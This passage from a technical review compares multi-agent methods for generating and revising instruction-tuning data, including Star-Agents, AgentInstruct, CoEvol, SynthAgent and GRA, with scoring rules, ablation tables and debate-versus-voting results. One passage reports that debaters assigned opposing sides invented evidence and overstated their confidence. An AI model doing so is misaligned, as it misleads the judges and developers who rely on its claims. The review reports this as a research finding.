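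The last column matters for anyone who plans to use a fine-tuned model to judge training data. The students compared pairs of summaries of 100 news articles, and the score is their average preference for their own model's summaries minus their average preference for the others. Fine-tuning reduced this self-preference in every case. Data from four sources reduced it more than data from one, though the difference was sometimes tiny for the 70B student, and human data reduced it most.

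### Star-Agents

Training on everything several models write means training on the weaker models' work too. *Star-Agents* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) added a selection step. Its seed data were 70,000 instruction-response pairs from Evol-Instruct, a dataset for which ChatGPT had made simple instructions more complex.

For each seed pair, Star-Agents draws several agent pairs at random from a pool of ten. In each agent pair, one model rewrites the instruction and the other writes a response to it. Certain "base" pairs run every time to supply an example for comparison.

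The system then estimates how useful each candidate would be to the student. It uses the Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) ratio, which compares how surprising a response $R$ is with and without its instruction $I$:

$$\text{IFD}(I, R) = \frac{\text{perplexity of } R \text{ given } I}{\text{perplexity of } R \text{ alone}}$$

A low ratio means the instruction makes the response much easier to predict. A ratio near 1 means the instruction barely helps, which suggests the model can't connect the response to the request. Star-Agents calculates the ratio for both the student and a larger model, then subtracts the larger model's ratio from the student's. If both ratios are low, the example is too easy to teach the student much. If both are high, it may be too hard or just bad. A wide gap suggests that a more capable model can follow the example but the student can't yet. The system divides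 each gap by the largest one, so the top candidate scores 1.

The gap is a weak indicator of quality, so ChatGPT compares each candidate with the base example. It gives 1 if the candidate is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the base example is better. The final score is the gap multiplied by ChatGPT's score, and the candidate with the highest final score goes into the dataset.

Suppose three agent pairs rewrite the timetable question from the first section. The first candidate explains the subtraction and gives 25 minutes. The second has a longer explanation but arrives at 35 minutes, and the judge misses the mistake and calls a tie. The third says only "25 minutes". With invented perplexities, the scores could be:

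| Candidate | IFD, student | IFD, larger model | Gap | Gap ÷ largest gap | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained, correct | 6.0 ÷ 8.0 = 0.75 | 3.0 ÷ 6.0 = 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Explained, wrong | 7.2 ÷ 9.0 = 0.80 | 3.5 ÷ 7.0 = 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Short, correct | 4.0 ÷ 8.0 = 0.50 | 2.7 ÷ 6.0 = 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.17 |

The first candidate wins. If the judge had preferred the second candidate to the base example because of its longer explanation, the second would have scored 1.00 and its wrong answer would have entered the dataset, because no other step in the procedure checks facts.

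Finally, Star-Agents makes successful agent pairs more likely to run again. It adds a small multiple of the winning pair's score to its probability, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If each of the ten pairs starts at 10%, the winning score is 0.83 and the multiplier is 0.01, the winner rises to $(0.10 + 0.0083)/1.0083$, or 10.74%, and the others fall to 9.92%. The system also stores good instructions along with the agent pairs that produced them. When a similar instruction comes up, it favours those pairs.

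Zhou and colleagues trained two student models and had GPT-4 score their answers out of 10 on three sets of test questions. The average scores were higher than with the original Evol-Instruct data, rising from 3.73 to 4.17 (12%) for Pythia-1B and from 6.35 to 6.95 (9%) for Llama-2-7B. They then tested the parts separately on Pythia.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original Evol-Instruct | 3.73 |
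| Candidates from several models, chosen at random | 3.62 |
| Candidates chosen by score | 3.97 |
| Chosen by score, with successful pairs sampled more often | 4.17 |

Using several models without selection gave a slightly lower score than using ChatGPT alone, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to low-quality responses from the weaker models. The score improved only when the system chose among the candidates, so the gain could come entirely from picking the best of many attempts rather than from using several models. Ruling this out would require a control in which ChatGPT writes ten candidates for each instruction and the system selects among them in the same way.

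The sampling rule also works against variety. By the end, the pairing of Mistral with ChatGPT had risen from about 10% of draws to 30%, and the pairing of Phi-2 with ChatGPT had fallen to nearly zero. ChatGPT was also the judge, and all four pairings in the paper's graph of these changes include it, so its preference for its own writing may have influenced which pairings stayed in use.

The models date from 2023 and early 2024. Apart from ChatGPT, the generators listed in the paper had between 2.7 and 14 billion parameters, and all were much weaker than current open models. A developer who mixed several strong models today might lose less quality before selection. The gaps in IFD would also differ for a modern student, so the 12% is a poor guide to what the method would achieve now.

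Later work suggests matching teacher models more closely to the student. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) uses a program to send each prompt only to the teacher likely to suit the student best. This matched or outperformed the alternatives tested, on both general instructions and maths.

A match between teacher and student matters partly because of style. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming answers from GPT-OSS-120B, and its scores fell by 3.25% on one test and 10.02% on another. When the teacher wrote the substance of each answer and the student wrote the connecting text in its own style, the scores rose by 11.25% and 6.68%. A dataset from four generators contains four styles, and possibly none is close to the student's.

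### One model in many roles

A developer can also keep one generator and vary its source material. Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues (2024) did this at Microsoft with a GPT-4-class model in *AgentInstruct*. Their pipeline starts from raw web articles, textbook chapters and computer code, so the variety of human writing carries over into the examples.

Each text passes through three groups of agents. The first group rewrites it in a form that suits a task. In the paper's example, a web page about uric acid becomes a short argument linking the acid to heart disease. For reading tasks, nine such agents write debates, poems, meeting transcripts and so on.

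Agents in the second group write instructions from a fixed list of types, 43 of them for reading comprehension. One resulting question is which of five statements would most strengthen the argument about uric acid. In the third group, a "suggester" proposes ways to make the question harder and an "editor" carries them out. Here the editor replaced two of the answer options with plausible-sounding research findings.

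To teach the use of software tools, AgentInstruct deliberately generates some requests that leave out required information. The model can respond by stopping and explaining why. Weber-Genzel and colleagues favoured similar behaviour for Alpaca tasks with missing inputs.

Mitra and colleagues produced about 22 million examples covering 17 skills, and added 3.8 million from earlier projects. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on all of them to make Orca-3, and on the 3.8 million alone to make Orca-2.5.

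| Benchmark | Mistral's own instruction-tuned model | Orca-2.5 | Orca-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 54.1 | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 58.6 | 60.3 | 70.0 |
| Standardised exams (AGIEval) | 40.5 | 42.7 | 56.8 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 48.6 | 45.3 | 49.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.5 | 27.7 | 28.1 |

The paper's headline gain of 54% in school maths is relative to Mistral's model. Orca-2.5 is the better comparison because it shares the older part of Orca-3's data, and Orca-3's gain over it is 12%. Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because Orca-3 trained on almost seven times as many examples. The results show that one strong model in many roles can produce very useful data, but they don't show how much the roles contributed.

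### More models or more varied prompts

In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly. They collected more than a million human comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos from 2018 and 2019, before language models could have written them, and had models from nine developers write new comments on the same videos. In one setting a single model wrote everything, and in another up to about 15 models shared the work. They also repeated both settings with instructions about which aspect of the video to write about, such as its technical details or a joke that fans would recognise.

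One model with assigned aspects produced comments with more varied subjects and wording than several models without them. Using several models with assigned aspects increased this variety only modestly further. Among the model-written comments, those from several models without aspects had the widest range of tone, such as emotion, humour and sarcasm, but the proportions matched human comments less well than when the models also had aspects. Human comments were the most varied on every measure. Changing the temperature and other sampling settings of a single model made almost no difference.

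The researchers extracted the aspects from the same human comments that they later used as the reference for coverage, which gave the aspects an unfair advantage. To test how much this mattered, they had a model propose aspects for newer videos without seeing any comments. The gap between generated and human comments stayed about the same, which suggests the advantage was not the main reason for the result.

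In one test, more variety did not make the training data better. Tripto and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise emotions from each set of comments. On human comments, the classifier scored 0.63 when trained on data from one model, 0.62 with data from several, and 0.64 with aspects, whether from one model or several. Training on human data also gave 0.64. Adding generated comments to human ones gave the best result, 0.66. Recognising seven emotions may need less variety than open conversation does, so this is weak evidence about chatbots.

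### How different are the models?

Using more models can't add much variety if models from different developers write similar responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 responses from each model to each request. Responses from a single model were very similar, with an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as similar. Among the 25 models the paper covers in detail, the average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model at the top of that range.

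Some of the overlaps were word for word. Two Qwen models gave the same nine words, beginning "Empower Your Journey", when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared several phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues could not determine the cause, but they mention shared training data and contamination from other models' output as possibilities.

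Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these similarity scores are less alarming than they look. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between responses to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will score far higher. As a fairer baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues used responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Some excess similarity remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

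Nobody has yet measured how similar people's answers to these requests are. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid online participants and abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Counting the metaphors themselves gives clearer evidence, because it does not depend on embeddings. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses included a river. In Jiang and colleagues' responses from 43 open models, the figure was 90.2%. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so this could partly reflect what people would write. Either way, it is a problem for a training set, because a developer who collects time metaphors from 15 models will get mostly river metaphors.

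A short calculation shows how quickly the benefit of extra models runs out. Let $w$ be the average distance between two responses from the same model and $b$ the average distance between responses from different models. If $K$ models contribute equally, two random responses come from the same model with probability $1/K$, so the average distance in the whole dataset is

$$\frac{w}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) b$$

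With $w = 0.18$ and $b = 0.25$, roughly in line with Jiang and colleagues' figures, the average distance is 0.18 for one model, 0.215 for two, 0.233 for four and 0.245 for fifteen, and it can never exceed 0.25. Four models give three-quarters of the possible gain, whatever the values of $w$ and $b$. Tripto and colleagues also saw a sharp early rise followed by diminishing returns. They found that models from the same developer were more alike than models from different ones, so it is better to add a model from a new developer than another from the same one. However, a fifteenth model might still contribute a few rare ideas that no other model produced, which an average can hide.

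Changing the prompt costs less than adding a model. Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. This nearly tripled the number of directions in which the pooled embeddings spread, from 43.7 to 120.2. The most common idea for each topic also fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a model could classify. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that was not statistically significant. The new prompt reliably produced fresher wording and fewer clichés, but it probably didn't produce many new ideas.

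## Agents that criticise and revise examples

Star-Agents chooses among finished candidates. Other systems have agents look for faults in an example and rewrite it, which can add new mistakes.

### Debate and editing in CoEvol

*CoEvol* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2024) presents an early system of this kind, which rewrites responses but not instructions. One language model plays five roles, including two debaters, an adviser and an editor. In the first round, one debater is prompted to argue that the response is accurate, and the other to argue that it isn't and suggest improvements. In the second round, each debater assesses the other's points. The adviser then reduces the discussion to at most three suggestions, which the editor uses to rewrite the response.

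A judge then compares the old and new responses twice, with their order swapped the second time. The new response replaces the old one only if it scores higher over the two comparisons. A judge that picks whichever response comes first will give each one win, so the old response stays. After a successful edit, the process repeats, for up to three rounds.

Li and colleagues applied CoEvol to 9,000 random Alpaca examples, with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in every role, and trained LLaMA-2-7B on the results. They also tested shorter versions of the pipeline. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench and on AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 rates a model's answers above those of a reference model.

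| Training data | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 original examples | 3.94 | 20.15 |
| 9,000 original examples | 2.28 | 8.31 |
| Editor alone, with no advice | 4.05 | 26.15 |
| Editor, with an adviser who sees only the request | 3.49 | 16.38 |
| Editor, with an adviser who also sees the response | 4.09 | 30.17 |
| Debate, adviser and editor | 4.17 | 38.25 |
| Full CoEvol, with the judge and repeated rounds | 4.32 | 43.55 |

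The editor alone produced half the total gain on AlpacaEval and 87% of it on MT-Bench. Most of the MT-Bench improvement therefore came from replacing Alpaca's responses with ChatGPT's, without any criticism. Advice helped only when the adviser had read the response, and general advice about the request made the data worse than no advice.

The debate added 8 points on AlpacaEval but only 0.08 on MT-Bench. Length may explain part of the difference. CoEvol's advisers mostly asked for more detail and explanation, and its edits made responses much longer. Li and colleagues note that human and machine evaluators usually prefer longer answers.

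Extra detail can also be wrong. The paper presents several answers from a model trained on CoEvol data as better than a baseline model's. One of the CoEvol model's answers compares the Sun to a small grape and the star VY Canis Majoris to a basketball. That would make the star about 15 times as wide as the Sun, but it is more than a thousand times as wide. The baseline model's answer has no such comparison.

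CoEvol also improved data that another method had already selected for quality. With the open model Mixtral in every role, it raised Mistral-7B's AlpacaEval score from 65.49% to 71.43% on single questions and from 80.08% to 89.76% on longer conversations. When people compared 50 pairs of answers, they preferred the CoEvol model's answer 14 times and the baseline's 8 times, with 28 ties, a difference that could easily be chance. Refining 6,000 single-question examples took about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs, or about 72 seconds of GPU time per example.

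### Evaluate, refine, review

CoEvol changes only the response, so it can't repair an incomplete request. *From Selection to Refinement* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) revises all three fields of an example.

Their method first sorts the data. Llama-3.1-70B, which plays all the expert roles, drops examples that involve no reasoning, which cuts Alpaca from 52,000 examples to about 35,000. It labels the rest high or low for correctness, completeness, clarity, consistency with the instruction, and logic. Since one model's labels may be biased, a program then groups similar examples into 132 clusters and ranks the examples within each cluster by label, then by difficulty, measured by the IFD ratio that Star-Agents also uses. The researchers chose to keep the top 80% of each cluster unchanged in the final dataset, which leaves roughly 7,000 examples to revise.

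Each of these goes through a loop:

1. A model answers the original request afresh.
2. An evaluator compares this answer with the response in the dataset and lists problems, such as a vague instruction or missing information.
3. A refiner rewrites the instruction and input.
4. A model answers the new request.
5. A reviewer compares the old request and its fresh answer with the new request and its answer.

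If the new version wins, the loop stops. If it loses, the reviewer explains why, and the system adds the explanation to the feedback that the refiner sees on its next attempt. After three failures, the system keeps the original request.

The dataset's response may no longer fit the new request, so in a final step the refiner picks out keywords from the new request and the old response and rewrites the response to match. The reviewer approved the new request based on a different answer and does not check the rewritten one, so a mistake the refiner makes in this step goes into the training set.

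### Is an invented table a repair?

The paper's main example is an Alpaca instruction to draw five insights from a table of customer complaints. The input describes the table but doesn't contain it. The original response lists findings anyway, including a downward trend. The evaluator flags that the table is missing and that the response describes patterns without suggesting actions. The refiner adds a "sample table" of complaints, and the final response pairs each finding with an action.

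Hu and colleagues describe this as filling a gap without introducing hallucination. The refiner did invent the table, but this does little harm because the student learns to write only the response, and nobody will mistake a sample for a record of real complaints. The original example was worse because it trained the student to describe data it had not been given.

The repair works only if the response matches the new table. There is a real risk that it doesn't, because the response was adapted from one written before the table existed. If it still reports the original's downward trend but the invented figures rise, the new example trains the student model to misread tables. A program could compare the stated trend with the numbers, but the method doesn't include this check. Readers can't check either, because the paper prints only the start of the table.

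Inventing the input is more dangerous when the request names something real. If an instruction asks for a summary of a particular news article, an invented article could attribute false statements to real people, and the student would be trained on a summary that repeats them. It is safer for the response to ask for the missing text, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues recommended and as AgentInstruct's tool-use data encouraged. Inventing every missing input also removes the examples that could teach a model to ask.

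Another published revision also carries a risk along with the repair. The original Alpaca question was "the probability of getting a heads after flipping a coin 3 times", and the original answer was 50%. The refiner changed the question to ask for at least one head and the answer to 7/8, which is correct. But 50% is also correct if the original question is about the next flip, so the refiner resolved an ambiguity as well as changing the answer.

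The other example comes from the human-written Dolly dataset. The original question is about the legal drinking age, and the response is about the United States. The revision specifies the United States, then adds a comparison with other countries. It gives the age in Canada as 18, although most provinces set it at 19. The original response didn't mention Canada.

### How much of the gain comes from revision

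Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each version of the data and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. The table shows these averages, with the number of training examples in brackets.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 54.33 (52,000) | 55.67 (15,000) |
| Selection by IFD alone | 58.47 (5,200) | 53.96 (1,500) |
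| Best selection method tested | 58.52 (5,000) | 56.74 (1,500) |
| Revision by CoachLM | 54.01 (52,000) | 55.45 (14,900) |
| Making instructions more complex (WizardLM) | 58.93 (70,000) | 57.79 (59,000) |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 61.02 (35,000) | 60.39 (12,000) |

On Alpaca, the full method gains 6.69 points over the original data. Selecting 5,200 examples by IFD without revising them gains 4.14 points, or 62% of that. This leaves 2.55 points, or 38%, for revision and everything else the method does. On Dolly, the best selection method gains only 1.07 of the full method's 4.72 points, which leaves 77% for the rest.

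Hu and colleagues also removed each part of their method in turn on Alpaca, which is a more direct test of revision.

| Version | Seven-test average | School maths (GSM8K) | Python problems (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 54.33 | 44.51 | 48.17 |
| Full method | 61.02 | 76.95 | 49.39 |
| Without sorting the examples | 57.65 | 75.13 | 43.90 |
| Without the refinement loop | 57.53 | 58.23 | 50.00 |
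| Without realigning the response | 56.47 | 83.47 | 15.85 |

Removing the loop lowers the score by 3.49 points, and about three-quarters of the drop comes from the maths test. Removing the realignment step lowers the score even more, but the entire drop comes from the coding test. On the other six benchmarks, the average is slightly higher without realignment (63.2 against 63.0). Hu and colleagues attribute the coding result to mismatches between requests and responses. Another possibility is that the unaligned data changed the format in which the student returns code, which can make a working program fail an automatic test.

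The maths scores also need to be compared with the student's scores before the extra fine-tuning, which the paper doesn't report. The student had already had instruction training, and *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured 73.9% for the same model on GSM8K, though with a different test set-up. Training on the original Alpaca data therefore probably made the student much worse at maths, perhaps because the short answers taught it to skip the working. If so, most of the apparent 32-point gain in maths comes from avoiding this damage. Selecting a tenth of the data could avoid much of the same damage simply by training the model less.

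The size of the remaining gain is doubtful too. Hu and colleagues tried 15 combinations of settings on Alpaca and reported the best as their main result. The other 14 average 58.8, about the same as selection by IFD alone. Moving from 132 clusters to 140 lowers the score from 61.02 to 57.90, nearly as much as removing the loop does, though such a small change in the number of clusters should hardly matter. The researchers appear to have chosen the settings using the same benchmarks, so luck probably inflated the 61.02 slightly.

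Other results suggest that the full method does improve the data. It raised the scores of four other student models by 2.3 to 4.7 points. With the Alpaca data, accuracy on IFEval rose from 58.6% to 71.9%. IFEval tests whether models follow precise instructions, and it played no part in the published comparison of settings. But all these results compare the full method with the original data, so they can't separate the effect of revision from that of selection.

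Three people with computer science backgrounds also compared the original and revised versions of 200 examples from each dataset, without labels showing which was which. They preferred the revised version in 78.5% of the Alpaca pairs and 83% of the Dolly pairs. But the revised Alpaca examples were on average more than five times as long as the originals, which could sway evaluators and would also reveal which version was revised. The evaluators did not count errors, so the proportion of revised examples with a false answer is unknown.

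The average rose from 59.81 with one round of revision to 59.89 with two and 61.02 with three, then fell to 58.68 with four and 57.93 with five. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to over-editing, although differences of this size could also be noise. One round gave 82% of the gain from three rounds.

The method is far cheaper than the expert review behind CoachLM. Processing all of Alpaca took 135 minutes on three A100 GPUs.

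### Correcting tasks against a real website

In both of these systems, agents find faults by reading. *SynthAgent* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) generates training data for models that operate websites, where agents can use the site itself to detect bad tasks. GPT-4.1 explores a site, clicks on something and proposes a larger task based on what it sees. Because it has seen only a small part of the site, it may propose buying a product in a colour that the shop doesn't sell.

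SynthAgent rewrites a task only when one of three things happens during an attempt:

- The page lacks something that the task requires.
- The task leaves out a necessary detail, such as a username.
- The agent stops making progress, for example because three actions in a row have no effect.

The new task has to fit what the site offers and stay close to the original. GPT-4.1 then reviews the full recording and removes steps that are no longer needed for the final task.

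The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the recordings and tested it on WebArena, a set of tasks on five kinds of website.

| Training data | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.80 |
| Full SynthAgent | 20.80 |
| Without systematic exploration of the site | 17.26 |
| Without cleaning the recordings | 16.81 |
| Without correcting tasks | 15.93 |
| Without correcting tasks or cleaning recordings | 15.93 |

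Correcting infeasible tasks helped most, but by a small margin. The percentages fit a test of 226 tasks, of which the full version completed 47, the version without task correction 36 and the version without cleaning 38. Task correction had a much clearer effect on the data. According to GPT-4.1, 96.5% of the final recordings completed their task, compared with 47.4% when SynthAgent didn't correct tasks.

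Explorer, an earlier method that refines the task at every step, shows that revising too freely can do harm. In Wang and colleagues' version, the task changed 8.6 times per recording, compared with 2.0 for SynthAgent, and 68.3% of the recordings ran out of steps. The model trained on them completed 4.44% of the test tasks, about half as many as before training.

### The case against debate

CoEvol uses a debate because two opposing critics might notice more than a single critic would. In most research on debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. Debate often does better than a single answer, though not reliably, and it uses far more computation. A fair test therefore compares it with a majority vote over the same number of independent answers.

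Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran this comparison with 23 small open models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. Three copies of the same model debated for three rounds, giving nine answers, and the control was a vote among nine independent answers.

| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

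Debate tied with voting on two of these tests and lost on the third. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because each model has to reread the others' answers. In teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed roughly flat through the fifth round.

Ferreira and colleagues found that giving the debaters personalities lowered accuracy, and that teams with three nearly identical personalities did worst. CoEvol also gives its debaters personalities, one optimistic and one critical. The personalities in the study were much stranger, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, so the result is only weak evidence against CoEvol's design.

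Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent holds a weight for each possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. Each time it reads a peer's answer, it adds one to the matching weight. Suppose every agent gives the right answer a weight of 3 and the wrong one a weight of 2, so each is right 60% of the time. After reading one peer, an agent's belief in the right answer rises to 4/6 with probability 0.6 or falls to 3/6 with probability 0.4. The average is

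$$0.6 \times \frac{4}{6} + 0.4 \times \frac{3}{6} = 0.6$$

The exchange changes individual agents' answers but, on average, doesn't make them more accurate. Voting helps, because the majority answer from five independent agents is correct 68% of the time.

The argument assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. If good reasons persuade better than bad ones, the average will rise. Choi and colleagues improved debate by changing the procedure so that correct answers had more influence. Debate can also do harm if confident mistakes persuade best. In one experiment in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the small model Ministral-3-8B got 24.7% of hard maths problems right in a single attempt, 48.3% after revising its work alone and 20.7% after debating with copies of itself.

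There are exceptions in which debate is more accurate than majority voting. *MADIAVE* (2025) used GPT-4o to infer product attributes that a listing doesn't state. With ten model calls for each method, debate reached 87.91% accuracy and majority voting 86.69%.

These results do not transfer directly to revising training data. A program can count votes when answers match, as with "25 minutes", but nine essays will all be worded differently, so a developer with open-ended examples needs another way to combine opinions. The debate in CoEvol produces advice for an editor, and Li and colleagues did not compare it with advice from several independent advisers using the same amount of computation. For examples with a short, checkable answer, voting seems to be a better use of computation than debate.

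### A different kind of debate

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that the usual rules of debate are at fault. They tested models on finding mistakes in other models' responses, a task close to checking generated data. Models that had to defend opposite answers invented evidence and overstated their confidence. When the goal was consensus, models dropped useful disagreements, and a strong model often gave up a correct judgment to agree with a weaker one.

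Their alternative tells the debaters to help a judge find the truth. Each debater has to support its claims with quotations, which a program checks against the source text. It also has to look for weaknesses in its own case and should concede the other debater's good points. If the two models agree at the start, the system skips the debate.

The main measure was F2, which combines recall (the share of errors found) with precision (the share of alarms that were right) and gives recall more weight. The table shows average F2 over ten runs, with GPT-4o-mini as both the first debater and the judge.

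| Method | Partner: Llama-3.1-70B | Partner: Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Partner alone | 77.3 | 62.4 |
| Opposing sides | 62.1 | 42.9 |
| Seeking consensus | 82.1 | 76.9 |
| Collaborative debate | 83.5 | 79.4 |

Collaborative debate between two models of similar ability scored 2.6 points higher than the better model alone, but when GPT-4o-mini was paired with a much weaker model, debate did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini alone. Chen and colleagues also report that debate beat repeated sampling from one model using the same amount of computation, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

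The improvement came from finding more errors, and false alarms remained common. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama in the paper's single-run results, the F1 and F2 scores imply that collaborative debate had a precision of only 63 to 65% on all three tasks, so more than a third of the responses it flagged were fine. A developer who deleted everything it flagged would lose a lot of good data. Sending flagged examples to a person or a reviser would waste less, though a reviser might damage good examples.

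In the first round of CoEvol's debate, the debaters take opposing sides, the arrangement that did worst here. The second round, in which they assess each other's points, may undo some of the harm. Nobody has tested CoEvol with collaborative debaters.

Newer models still tend to hold their positions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling debate 50 opinion questions. Hostile instructions greatly changed how much the models said they agreed with each other, but the models kept their original choice in 92.2 to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the configuration. When a private instruction forced one model to oppose its partner, the partner changed its choice 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. The questions have no correct answers, so the study can't show whether the models should have changed their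 minds, but it does show that a heated exchange between agents is poor evidence that either has reconsidered its position.

Qian suggests giving debaters different information or tools, because models that share the same prompt and much of the same knowledge can give each other little new information. SynthAgent's corrections had a separate source of information, the website, which could show that the model that wrote the task was wrong. In CoEvol and in Hu and colleagues' loop, every agent works from the same text, and none can look up a fact such as the drinking age in Canada.

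## Peer review among small models in GRA

CoEvol and the refinement loop by Hu and colleagues each used a single model for all the expert roles. Gao, Pei and colleagues (2025) divided the work among five models from different developers, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in *A Strategic Coordination Framework of Small LMs Matches Large LMs*. Their system, GRA, imitates the peer review of scientific papers and is named after its three roles (Generator, Reviewer and Adjudicator). They report that data from GRA match or beat data from a single model with 72 billion parameters.

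### How GRA makes an example

GRA starts from an existing instruction dataset, whose examples serve as seeds. The small models assign each seed to one of seven domains, such as maths, coding or role play, and write three keywords and a short summary for it. For each new example, a program picks one model at random as the Generator. The Generator reads the keywords and summaries of a few seeds from one domain, makes up three new keywords, turns them into an instruction and answers it.

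In one published example, the two seeds were a speech by Cleopatra about Caesar and Mark Antony, and a comic monologue about food in Guangzhou. The Generator's keywords were "Fantasy", "Adventure" and "Quest". Its instruction was a question to a hero about what to do first in the search for a magic crystal, and its response was to consult the village elders.

Three other models then act as Reviewers. They judge the instruction first, with three yes-or-no tests:

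- **Reasonableness:** can a model carry it out?
- **Completeness:** does it contain all the information the task needs?
- **Clarity:** is the wording precise and unambiguous?

A single "no" from any Reviewer rejects the instruction. This rule should work well for catching missing inputs. If each Reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing that a timetable is missing, and they judge independently, at least one will notice 94% of the time. But a sound instruction needs nine "yes" answers to pass. If each answer is wrongly "no" 3% of the time, GRA rejects 24% of sound instructions.

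### The rule for responses

Each Reviewer gives the response six scores out of 10, for correctness, clarity, completeness, relevance, coherence and ethicality. The average of the six is that Reviewer's overall score. GRA then calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the three overall scores $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$:

$$\mu = \frac{s_1+s_2+s_3}{3}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{(s_1-\mu)^2+(s_2-\mu)^2+(s_3-\mu)^2}{3}}$$

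It rejects the example if $\mu$ is below 8. Otherwise, it accepts the example if $\sigma$ is at most 1.5 and sends it to the Adjudicator if $\sigma$ is higher.

| Reviewers' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, 7 | 7.33 | 0.47 | Reject |
| 9, 9, 8 | 8.67 | 0.47 | Accept |
| 10, 10, 6 | 8.67 | 1.89 | Adjudicator decides |
| 9, 9, 9, for a false claim that all three believe | 9.00 | 0 | Accept |

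In the last row, the Reviewers might all wrongly treat international students in Australia as eligible for Medicare after a year. GRA treats their perfect agreement as a sign of reliability, so the Adjudicator never sees the example. The benefit of using three Reviewers instead of one therefore depends on how often different models make the same mistake. At least two of the five models probably share many mistakes, because Tulu-3-8B and another model in the group were both trained from the same Llama 3.1 base model.

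Of the five models, one generates the example, three review it, and the fifth is the Adjudicator. The Adjudicator reads the Reviewers' comments and scores the response on the same six criteria, and GRA keeps the example if the new average is at least 8. The Adjudicator can only remove examples, because GRA rejects those with a low mean Reviewer score before they reach it. Scores of 10, 10 and 3 show even more disagreement than 10, 10 and 6, but their mean is 7.67, so GRA rejects the example.

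Gao and colleagues illustrate the rule with a request to add up every number up to 100 that is a multiple of both 3 and 5. The response gave 90, but the correct answer is 315. Two Reviewers gave it 9 out of 10 for correctness and nearly full marks overall, and one praised its "clear and correct explanation". The third noticed the error and gave it 4.5 overall. The overall scores had a mean of exactly 8 and a standard deviation of 2.48, so the example went to the Adjudicator, which rejected it.

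The third Reviewer succeeded partly by giving low marks for everything, including relevance and ethicality. A response with 0 for correctness and 10 for everything else averages 8.33. If all three Reviewers had recognised the wrong sum and scored the response that way, GRA would have accepted it. A separate minimum score for correctness would prevent this.

Finally, a program drops any example too similar to one already in the pool. The rest join the pool and supply keywords and summaries for the next round. Gao and colleagues ran five rounds, each adding about 10,000 examples.

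### Small models against a large one

They fine-tuned two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on each dataset. The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks covering maths, coding, reasoning and general ability.

| Student | Seed dataset | Seed data alone | GRA | Data from Qwen2.5-32B | Data from Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 49.32 | 60.36 | 55.36 | 53.03 |
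| | WizardLM | 45.71 | 62.17 | 52.33 | 52.93 |
| | Condor | 50.61 | 61.12 | 54.93 | 51.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 45.88 | 52.13 | 51.71 | 52.68 |
| | WizardLM | 46.59 | 50.92 | 51.10 | 52.18 |
| | Condor | 43.04 | 51.60 | 51.81 | 51.56 |

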